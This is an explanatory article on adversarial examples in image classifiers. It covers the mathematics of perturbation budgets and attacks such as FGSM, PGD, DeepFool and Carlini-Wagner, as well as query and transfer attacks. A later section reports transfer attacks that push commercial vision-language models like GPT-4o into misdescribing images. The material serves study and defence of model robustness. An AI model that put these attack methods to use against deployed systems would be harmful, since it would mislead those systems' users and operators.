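# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: how small perturbations flip confident predictions and why it matters

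## What is an adversarial example, and how was it discovered?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it although its true class is unchanged. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network then gives the picture a wrong label, such as "ostrich", often with high confidence. Computer-security researchers had been evading spam filters in a similar way since 2004, but the effect became widely known only after December 2013, when a group mostly at Google and New York University reported it in deep networks for image recognition. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe defence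 as a well-known challenge that needs more research.

### From pixels to a prediction

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so a 32×32 image has 3,072 numbers and a 224×224 image has 150,528. Each value is normally a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The whole image can be treated as one point in a space with one dimension per number, and much of the theory of adversarial examples concerns distances in that space.

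The classifier is a function that takes such a list $x$ and returns one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$. A formula with the name softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $p_i$, and that value is its confidence. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. This loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near 1, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0. The training program computes the gradient of the loss (how fast the loss changes as each weight changes), moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the training images.

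Differentiating the loss with respect to the image instead of the weights, which stay fixed, gives the input gradient. For each pixel value, this is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient with little computation and use it to find the small changes that raise the loss most. The fast gradient sign method, an attack from 2014, computes it only once.

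Research on adversarial examples often uses three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers), including 60,000 training images. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The usual version of ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and many networks take them as inputs of 224 by 224 pixels.

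### What the attacker may change

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for defences, give the definition that most of the field works with. Let $y$ be the true label of $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the set of changes open to the attacker. A perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta$$

that is, if the top-scoring class is wrong and the change is a permitted one. A lot hangs on $\Delta$. Without it the attacker could paste in a photograph of some other object, and nobody would count the new label as a mistake. The usual choice is every perturbation whose size is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, with $\epsilon$ small enough that all the images within reach should keep their true label.

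The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. On CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity limit is 8/255. A red value of 100 can then become anything from 92 to 108, a shift of at most 3% of the full range, and all 3,072 values in the image can shift by that much at once, each in whichever direction most helps the attack. The usual L2 limit on the same images is 0.5, which an attacker could use to move a single value by 127 levels or every value by a little over 2. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74, far above that limit. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues set the L-infinity limit at 4/255.

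Attacks also differ in their aim and in the attacker's access to the model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose beforehand. (Security researchers sometimes use "targeted" for an attack on particular victims, so *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls targeted attacks "error-specific" and untargeted ones "error-generic".) A white-box attacker knows the model's weights. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's answers. White-box access is mainly useful for testing, because it shows how a model performs against the strongest possible attacker, even if a real attacker seems unlikely to have it.

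Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. This figure is an upper bound, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means, roughly, that no known method stays feasible as the problem grows.

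### Spam, malware and an altered 3

The idea is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed how to get spam past a linear filter. Such a filter scores a message by adding up a weight for each word. The spammer disguises words that count against the message and adds words that count in its favour, starting with the largest weights to change few words and keep the text readable.

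For a while, it seemed that nonlinear classifiers might resist such attacks. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinear transformation, which they thought was hard to invert. Biggio and Roli instead attributed it to the attack, which they considered good enough for linear models but too crude for this one. An attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change the input.

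Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built their attack on that observation. Their classifiers have two classes and a score $g(x)$, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. From a malicious sample $x^0$ the attack searches for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The attack steps down the gradient of $g$, and whenever a step overshoots the permitted distance, it moves the point back to that limit. It continues past $g = 0$, the decision boundary where the predicted class changes, and goes as far as the limit allows. An input that has only just crossed the boundary would stop working as soon as the defender shifted the threshold slightly.

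They tried this first on MNIST, against a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can) trained to tell 3s from 7s. The attacker could change the grey levels by a total of 5,000, out of a maximum of nearly 200,000 for a 784-pixel image. The classifier reliably labelled the altered 3 as a 7, though it only weakly resembled one. For PDF files, the features were keyword counts, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Adding five to ten keywords defeated the linear classifier almost every time. Attackers without access to the model did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files that they had labelled with the target model's outputs. This was an early case of transfer, in which a perturbation made for one model also works against another.

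The neural networks in that experiment appeared more robust because their output was so flat far from the boundary that the gradient was almost zero. For many files, the descent made no progress. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that steered the search towards regions full of legitimate files, the attack succeeded far more often.

### The ostrich images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) arrived at much the same method without thinking about attackers. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would switch an image's predicted class. They expected to see backgrounds shift or objects change shape, by the same account, but the resulting changes were almost invisible.

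Their set-up takes an image $x$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a label $l$ of the experimenter's choosing. The task is to

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $f$ returns the predicted label, $m$ is the number of pixel values and $r$ is the perturbation (their letter for $\delta$). In words, find the nearest image that the network labels $l$, and make sure that it is still a legal image. The exact problem is hard. The condition $f(x+r)=l$ either holds or fails, with no slope in between for an optimiser to follow, so they swapped it for a smooth one:

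$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The first term penalises the size of the change, the second penalises the network's failure to give the label $l$, and the constant $c$ sets their relative weight. The researchers solved this with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and searched over values of $c$ for a small perturbation that produced $l$. With a convex loss, this would give the exact minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the perturbations they found are approximations and may be larger than the true minimum.

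It worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. The pictures that people remember come from AlexNet, the ImageNet network of 2012. On the left are photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. On the right are near-copies, and AlexNet's label for every one of them is "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The images were a strictly random choice, with no selection afterwards. Over 64 examples the average distortion was 0.0065, where distortion means the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

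$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}{n}}$$

On the scale from 0 to 255 that is about 1.7 levels. For the printed figure they magnified the differences tenfold.

An experiment on MNIST showed that the direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size, so a general weakness to noise does not explain adversarial examples. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values between 0 and 1, made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of the images right. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of about 0.06, about sixteen times smaller, reduced accuracy to 0%. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that optimisation finds easily but random sampling around an image hardly ever hits.

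Poor accuracy did not explain the vulnerability either. Average distortions of only 0.058 and 0.065 reduced two small networks' accuracy on the training images to zero, even though the networks had test errors of around 1.6%. A linear classifier with a 20% test error, trained with a heavy penalty that kept its weights small, required an average distortion of 0.14. In this small set of models, tested on an easy dataset, the more accurate ones were less stable.

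### Why it surprised people

A network that does well on images it has never processed before seems to have learned something about the objects in them. Szegedy and colleagues described the underlying assumption that, within a small enough radius of a training image, the model should give the correct class a high probability, because tiny changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. Many older methods rely on this kind of smoothness. Researchers took it for granted close to the training images and expected any failures to occur far from them, for example when an object appeared from an unfamiliar angle. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compared what the classifiers had learned to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only on naturally occurring images.

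A classifier can be accurate on test images and still be unstable, because test accuracy is an average over naturally occurring images, and adversarial examples almost never occur naturally. Szegedy and colleagues compared them to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line yet lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. Adversarial inputs might likewise be extremely rare and still lie close to virtually every test image. Szegedy and colleagues offered this only as a possibility and said they did not know how often such inputs occur. Slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, which appeared online in 2019 as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, argue more bluntly that the network is doing what it was designed to do, since there are big gaps around every training image and nothing in the training objective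 bears on small-scale continuity inside them.

Szegedy and colleagues also worked out how much instability AlexNet's weights leave room for. For each layer $\phi_k$ they computed a constant $L_k$ that caps how far the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs:

$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k \|r\|$$

The caps for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, so a tiny change at the input could in principle become an enormous one at the output. A small enough product would have proved that adversarial examples do not exist, but a large one does not show that they do, because it is only an upper limit.

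In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, crediting it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024).

### Small is not the same as invisible

A norm measures how much pixel values change, which is an unreliable guide to whether people can see the change. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left leaves it looking the same, yet changes the values along every sharp edge by far more than 8 levels. Conversely, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 may well show up as a visible speck if it is concentrated in a single value. People often call adversarial perturbations imperceptible, and those in the ostrich images were, but on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues let every pixel change by a quarter of the full range, which anyone can see. That budget preserves the label but isn't meant to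 preserve the image's appearance. They defended it by arguing that the digits are essentially black and white and that people still read them without difficulty.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, citing evidence that even simple detection algorithms catch the altered images almost every time, and more easily still at higher resolutions. This evidence doesn't show whether a person would notice the changes, or whether an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it. Croce and colleagues treat resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a model that resists them may still fail when someone rotates the image or alters its colours.

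Attackers have no particular reason to want the smallest perturbation. Biggio and Roli call the belief that they do the main misconception about adversarial examples. Researchers look for the smallest perturbation to measure how sensitive a network is, but someone trying to evade the network will change the image as much as the limits allow, to make the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

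### Why the reported confidence misleads

Pushing an image's logits far enough toward a wrong class also makes the classifier confident in that class, because the prediction and the confidence come from the same logits. Softmax computes probabilities using only the differences between logits. With two classes and a gap of 5 between them, the leading class gets 99.3%, whatever produced the gap. An attacker who turns a gap of +5 into one of −5 therefore gets a wrong answer exactly as confident as the right one was. Softmax also doesn't let the classifier abstain, because the probabilities over the classes its designers chose must add up to one, even for an image that belongs to none of them.

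Biggio and colleagues identified a deeper reason in 2013. A classifier's output estimates how probable a label is given the input, but not how likely that input was to occur. In regions without training data, training hardly constrains the output, so it can take almost any value, including a very high one.

In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, one network got 89.4% of adversarial MNIST digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Another got 87% wrong on CIFAR-10 and gave the incorrect labels an average probability of 96.6%. The Carnegie Mellon notes quote work by Nguyen and colleagues, who produced patterns that people cannot recognise but that networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence. These patterns are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they have no true class to preserve. By contrast, Croce and colleagues found that networks trained against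 attacks tend to be significantly underconfident on ordinary images, meaning they are right more often than their stated probabilities imply.

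## How is a perturbation that changes the prediction found?

The optimiser behind the ostrich images finds very small perturbations, but it is slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) timed it at more than 50 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a 2015 laptop. Most later methods are faster, and some work without the model's weights. Those that use the weights rely on the input gradient, either to find the perturbation that gives the highest loss within a fixed size limit or to find the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label.

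### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the cheapest of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method. It treats the loss as if it were linear around the image:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the input gradient's entry for pixel value $i$. Each pixel value has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can choose each change separately. With an L-infinity budget, the best choice is $+\epsilon$ wherever $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ wherever it is negative:

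$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient changes by the maximum allowed amount, even if it barely affects the loss. Including these less influential values doesn't make the perturbation larger under the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change, and their small effects add up over thousands of pixels. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label instead and steps in the opposite direction to reduce that loss.

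For a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives the most damaging perturbation that the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and perturbing the images with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the formula only approximates the most damaging perturbation, and the attack takes its whole step without checking whether the gradient still points the same way at the end.

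Goodfellow and colleagues produced the best-known picture in the field by applying this method to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from Google, with $\epsilon = 0.007$. On the scale that GoogLeNet uses internally, this moves each colour value by roughly one level out of 256, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy, which looks identical, "gibbon" with 99.3%.

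On MNIST the budget was much larger, at $\epsilon = 0.25$. A shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The deeper network from the previous section, a maxout network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got fewer wrong (89.4%) but with a higher average confidence of 97.6%.

### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

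An obvious improvement is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this with the fast gradient sign method, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the result, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard tool for testing defences. Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

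where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ (the projection) moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. With an L-infinity budget, projection is just clipping. No value may end up more than $\epsilon$ from where it started, or outside the range from 0 to 1.

For example, an attacker might start with a three-pixel image, $(0.50, 0.20, 0.80)$, a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02. If the gradient's signs are $(+, -, +)$, the first step leads to $(0.52, 0.18, 0.82)$. Each value has moved by 0.02, which is within the budget, so no clipping is needed. The attacker then computes the gradient at this new point. If its signs are now $(+, -, -)$, the second step leads to $(0.54, 0.16, 0.80)$. The first two values are now 0.04 from the original, so clipping returns them to 0.53 and 0.17, which gives $(0.53, 0.17, 0.80)$.

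With the same budget, the fast gradient sign method would have moved in one step to $(0.53, 0.17, 0.83)$. It would have raised the third pixel as far as the budget allowed, based on a gradient that held only at the starting point, an error that PGD corrected after one step.

Mądry and colleagues also start each run from a random point inside the budget instead of from the image, because a search that always climbs can get stuck on a local maximum, which is higher than its surroundings but not the highest point overall. To see how much the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were almost the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network able to resist PGD would also resist those attacks. They acknowledged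 that their runs could have missed isolated, much higher maxima. Later test suites such as AutoAttack combine PGD with other attacks because one method can fail where another succeeds.

The extra steps matter most against networks that have some resistance to attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand perturbations of up to 8 levels, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Twenty steps of 2 levels each could move a value by 40 levels, five times the limit, so the attack relies heavily on clipping to keep the changes within 8 levels. On MNIST, their best network scored 95.6% under the one-step attack and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. Only the attack changed between these measurements, so a one-step test alone would have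 put the MNIST network's error under attack at 4.4%, when it was at least 10.7%.

### The nearest mistake: DeepFool

Some questions call for a distance instead of a budget: how far is this image from the nearest one that the model gets wrong? For a linear classifier with two classes, basic geometry gives the answer. If the score is $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and the class depends on its sign, the boundary is the flat surface where $f(x) = 0$, and the shortest way there is straight along $w$:

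$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

For example, if $w = (3, 4)$ and the score is 5, the shortest perturbation that brings the score to 0 is $(-0.6, -0.8)$, which has length 1.

DeepFool applies this formula repeatedly to a nonlinear network. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to where that approximation places the boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to the boundary with each other class and moves toward the closest boundary. The search often ends on the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

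Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each perturbation's L2 norm as a fraction of the image's L2 norm. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed 0.19% on average and the fast gradient sign method 4.7%, about 25 times as much. Comparing them on L2 is a little unfair, because the fast gradient sign method spreads its changes over every pixel to suit the L-infinity norm. DeepFool's perturbations were only slightly smaller than those from Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser, which minimises L2, but on a CIFAR-10 network DeepFool took about 1.1 seconds and the optimiser more than 50. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, and it can't target a chosen class because it moves the image towards the nearest boundary.

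### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted an attack strong enough to test a promising defence. They kept Szegedy and colleagues' two-part objective, but moved the constant $c$ so that it multiplies the penalty for missing the target label $t$. They also examined the penalty more closely, comparing seven versions of it on MNIST. The quality of the perturbations differed by a factor of three between the best version and the worst, which was the cross-entropy loss that earlier work had mostly used.

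Their explanation has to do with softmax. When a network is confident in the right answer, the probability of the target class is close to zero and hardly changes as the image moves, so the gradient there is minute. They measured about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to get the search moving is then roughly a million times too large once it has moved, and from that point on the search ignores the size of the perturbation. The logits don't have this problem, because they change almost linearly along the way. Carlini and Wagner therefore wrote the penalty in terms of logits:

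$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

and minimised

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The penalty is the highest competing logit minus the target's logit, and it stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, this happens as soon as the two logits are equal. An attacker who wants a more confident mistake can set $\kappa = 5$, so that the search continues until the target leads by 5, but this requires a larger perturbation.

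To keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, they wrote it as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which stays in that range for any $w$, and searched over $w$. When they compared the seven penalties, they tried 20 values of $c$ for each image with 10,000 steps each. That is up to 200,000 gradient computations, while the fast gradient sign method uses one. Each attack in their study still took at most a few minutes per image.

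The L-infinity version needed a different penalty because that norm depends only on the largest change. When an optimiser reduces one pixel's change, another pixel's becomes the largest, and the optimiser alternates between the two. Carlini and Wagner penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time the search got all the changes below it. They compared this version with two others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3, a later Google network, had classified correctly. The entries give the average L-infinity size of the successful perturbations and, in brackets, the share of attempts that succeeded.

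| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

A perturbation of size 0.004 is one pixel level out of 255. An undefended network is so easy to fool that the three attacks look equally good when any wrong answer will do. Their results differ only when the attacker wants a particular class. In that case, a single step nearly always fails, while repeated steps nearly always succeed.

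Carlini and Wagner's untargeted perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 input, a perturbation of 0.32 changes each value by about a sixth of a level, which is too little to store in an ordinary image file. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded every value to a whole level, and when rounding made the attack fail, they changed one value at a time to make it work again. Much of the earlier work had ignored rounding, which hardly matters when every pixel changes by 10% of the range.

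PGD suits a fixed perturbation budget, so most reported figures for robust accuracy are based on it. Minimal-distortion attacks give a distance for each image, and the accuracy at any budget is the fraction of images whose distance exceeds it. DeepFool gives that distance quickly if any wrong class will do. Carlini and Wagner's attack is slower, but it can target a specific class and finds smaller perturbations. The one-step method is now useful mainly for producing many perturbed images with little computation, as during training.

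### Attacking through queries

Without the weights, an attacker can't compute the gradient but can estimate it from the model's answers. If the model returns probabilities, two queries are enough to measure the slope for one pixel value:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is an image that is zero everywhere except at value $i$, and $h$ is a small number. This must be done for every value, so a full gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. PGD needs a new gradient at each step.

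Practical attacks use a rougher estimate of the gradient. They add a random pattern to the whole image, measure how much the loss changes, and average many such patterns, each weighted by that change. Sign-based steps tolerate the noise in this average fairly well because they use only the direction of each pixel's change, not its size. Other attacks don't use gradients. They make a random change and keep it only if the score of the correct class drops.

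Some services return only the final label, which stays the same until the image crosses a boundary, so small changes usually have no visible effect. Decision-only attacks therefore start from an image that already has a different label, such as a photograph of something else, and move towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Repeatedly halving the interval between the two images locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between them after ten queries. The attacker then tests random points nearby, uses their labels to estimate how the boundary is tilted, moves along it to a place closer to the original, and repeats. The result approaches a minimal perturbation like the one DeepFool computes, but requires many more queries.

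The main practical obstacle to query-based attacks is the number of queries they need. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the drawback of such attacks in general. A commercial service can also charge for each query or block a customer who sends thousands of nearly identical pictures.

### One pattern for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the prediction for most images when added to them. To compute one, the attacker goes through a collection of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's prediction, the attacker adds the small extra change needed, then clips the total to stay within the size limit. After enough passes, the pattern often works on images outside the collection too. The attacker can then add it to new images without computing a gradient or querying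 the model.

The linear classifier for 3s and 7s shows why such patterns can exist. Its gradient has the same signs for every 3 and the opposite signs for every 7, so one fixed pattern, added to one digit and subtracted from the other, produced the entire 99% error rate. Deep networks are less regular, but Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a perturbation's direction matters more than the exact point in space, and concluded that perturbations should carry over from one clean image to another.

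### Transfer from one model to another

An attacker who can't query the target model can perturb images to fool a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured how often this works in the paper with the ostrich images. For each of six small models, they minimally perturbed MNIST training digits to fool it, then tested those digits on the other five. The table gives the error rates for five of the six models. The linear classifiers differ in how heavily training penalised large weights. The bracketed numbers are the average distortions.

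| Perturbations made for | Linear, light penalty | Linear, medium | Linear, heavy | Two hidden layers | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered digits) | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Linear, light (0.062) | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium (0.1) | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 9.8% |
| Linear, heavy (0.14) | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 34.4% |
| Two hidden layers (0.058) | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 2% |
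| Autoencoder (0.086) | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 100% |

When perturbations made for one model are applied to another, the error rate ranges from 2% to 87.1%. Some of the middling figures do not reflect transfer. The heavily penalised linear model already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered digits, so an error rate of 21.1% or 22.7% means that the perturbations had almost no effect on it. The perturbations that transferred best were also the largest. Each perturbation was the smallest that fooled the model it was made for, and the more robust linear models required larger ones, which then caused more errors in other models. The error rates in the table therefore depend on both the similarity of the models and the size of the perturbations.

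In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Minimal perturbations made for networks trained on one half, with a distortion of about 0.06, caused errors of only 5% to 8% in networks trained on the other half, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 in the same direction, the errors rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. So the same direction produced errors in both sets of networks, but the original perturbations were often slightly too small to cross the second set's decision boundaries.

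Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar pattern with a larger budget of 0.25. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. The group's error rate was 91.1% on perturbations aimed at the whole group and 87.9% on perturbations aimed at one member. Models also often agree on the wrong answer. When a maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class in 84.6% of cases. Later sections discuss competing explanations for this.

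### What makes perturbations transfer better

Larger perturbations can improve transfer, and so can aiming for a confident mistake. Carlini and Wagner raised $\kappa$ to push perturbed images well past the boundary of an ordinary network, and those images also fooled a network protected by the defence they were testing.

A stronger attack on the substitute does not necessarily transfer better. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with perturbations made for a separately trained copy. One-step perturbations reduced its accuracy to 67.0% and PGD to 64.2%, a difference of under 3 points. With direct access to the weights, the best PGD run reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the one-step attack did. PGD with Carlini and Wagner's penalty as its loss was almost as effective as ordinary PGD when run on the network itself, reducing accuracy to 46.8%, but it only reduced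 accuracy to 78.7% by transfer. A thorough search seems to rely on details of the substitute that the target doesn't share.

The choice of substitute mattered even more in these tests. When Mądry and colleagues used a copy of the same network trained only on unaltered images as the substitute, PGD reduced the robust network's accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%. They also found that larger networks, and networks trained against stronger attacks, were harder to fool by transfer.

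Most techniques for improving transfer try to stop the search from fitting one substitute too closely. With momentum, each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^t + \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}$$

Here $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and $\epsilon$ is the step size. Directions that persist from step to step build up, and those that keep reversing cancel out. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) credits this accumulation with speeding up the search and improving transfer. Attackers also average the gradient over several substitute models, or over randomly cropped and resized versions of the image, so that the perturbation can't depend on one model's quirks or on the exact position of each pixel.

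### Commercial vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Many systems that interpret pictures today are vision-language models such as GPT-4o, which take images and text and reply in text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Their developers keep the weights private, so outsiders mostly attack them by transfer, often from CLIP, a family of openly available models. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, which turn each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. A picture and a caption that belong together have embeddings that point in similar directions. An attacker can alter a photograph until its CLIP embedding resembles that of a different target picture, then check whether a commercial model describes the target.

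This worked poorly for some time. Li and colleagues report that an earlier attack succeeded 22% of the time on Google's Bard. In failures of three earlier attacks, they found that the perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and that commercial models often described the result vaguely, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Vague answers made up 6% to 76% of the failures, depending on the attack and the model. The models evidently detected something odd in the image, but not the content the attacker wanted.

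Their own attack compares random crops of the photograph with the target, using three CLIP models together. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 by their scoring, which checks whether the model's description matches the target. Their main tests used 100 images. Matching whole pictures instead of crops produced the highest similarity to the target on the CLIP models but the lowest success rate on the commercial ones, which is consistent with the idea that attacks can fit a substitute model too closely.

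Papers from 2026 report lower figures, but they measure different things. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) made perturbations on ALBEF, an open model that matches pictures with captions, and counted an attack as successful if the attacked model's caption no longer fitted the picture closely enough, as measured by CLIP. Its method raised the success rate from 52.7% to 67.7% on Claude 3.5 and from 58.7% to 67.5% on GPT-4o. A likely reason these rates are below the 90% for GPT-4o is that the perturbations were made on only one substitute model, though differences in scoring could also account for the gap. A harder task can't explain it, because spoiling a caption is easier than making the model describe a chosen object.

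*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, the newest commercial model in this group. Direct transfer was less effective on commercial models than on open ones, so the paper added several substitute models and varied inputs to every attack in its comparison. With those additions, its method did better than earlier attacks on all three commercial models.

*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) provides the clearest comparison between generations. It tested the same kind of attack on four of OpenAI's smaller models, which had to judge whether a picture and a caption matched. An existing attack, with ALBEF as the substitute, succeeded on 69.0% of pairs with GPT-4.1 nano and 68.6% with GPT-4.1 mini, but on only 32.9% with GPT-5 nano and 47.4% with GPT-5 mini. The attack alters the caption as well as the picture, so these rates overstate what a perturbed image could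 do alone. The test doesn't show why the newer models did better. Its perturbations were made without using those models, so it is weak evidence of how they would fare against an attacker who had their weights.

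## Do near-linear behaviour and the placement of decision boundaries explain it?

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Critics of that idea have mostly turned to geometry, asking why the decision boundary runs so close to correctly classified images.

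### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation changes its score by a separate sum:

$$w \cdot (x+\delta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \delta$$

The fast gradient sign method produces the worst perturbation within an L-infinity budget by moving every value by $\epsilon$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, this shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even when the budget is fixed.

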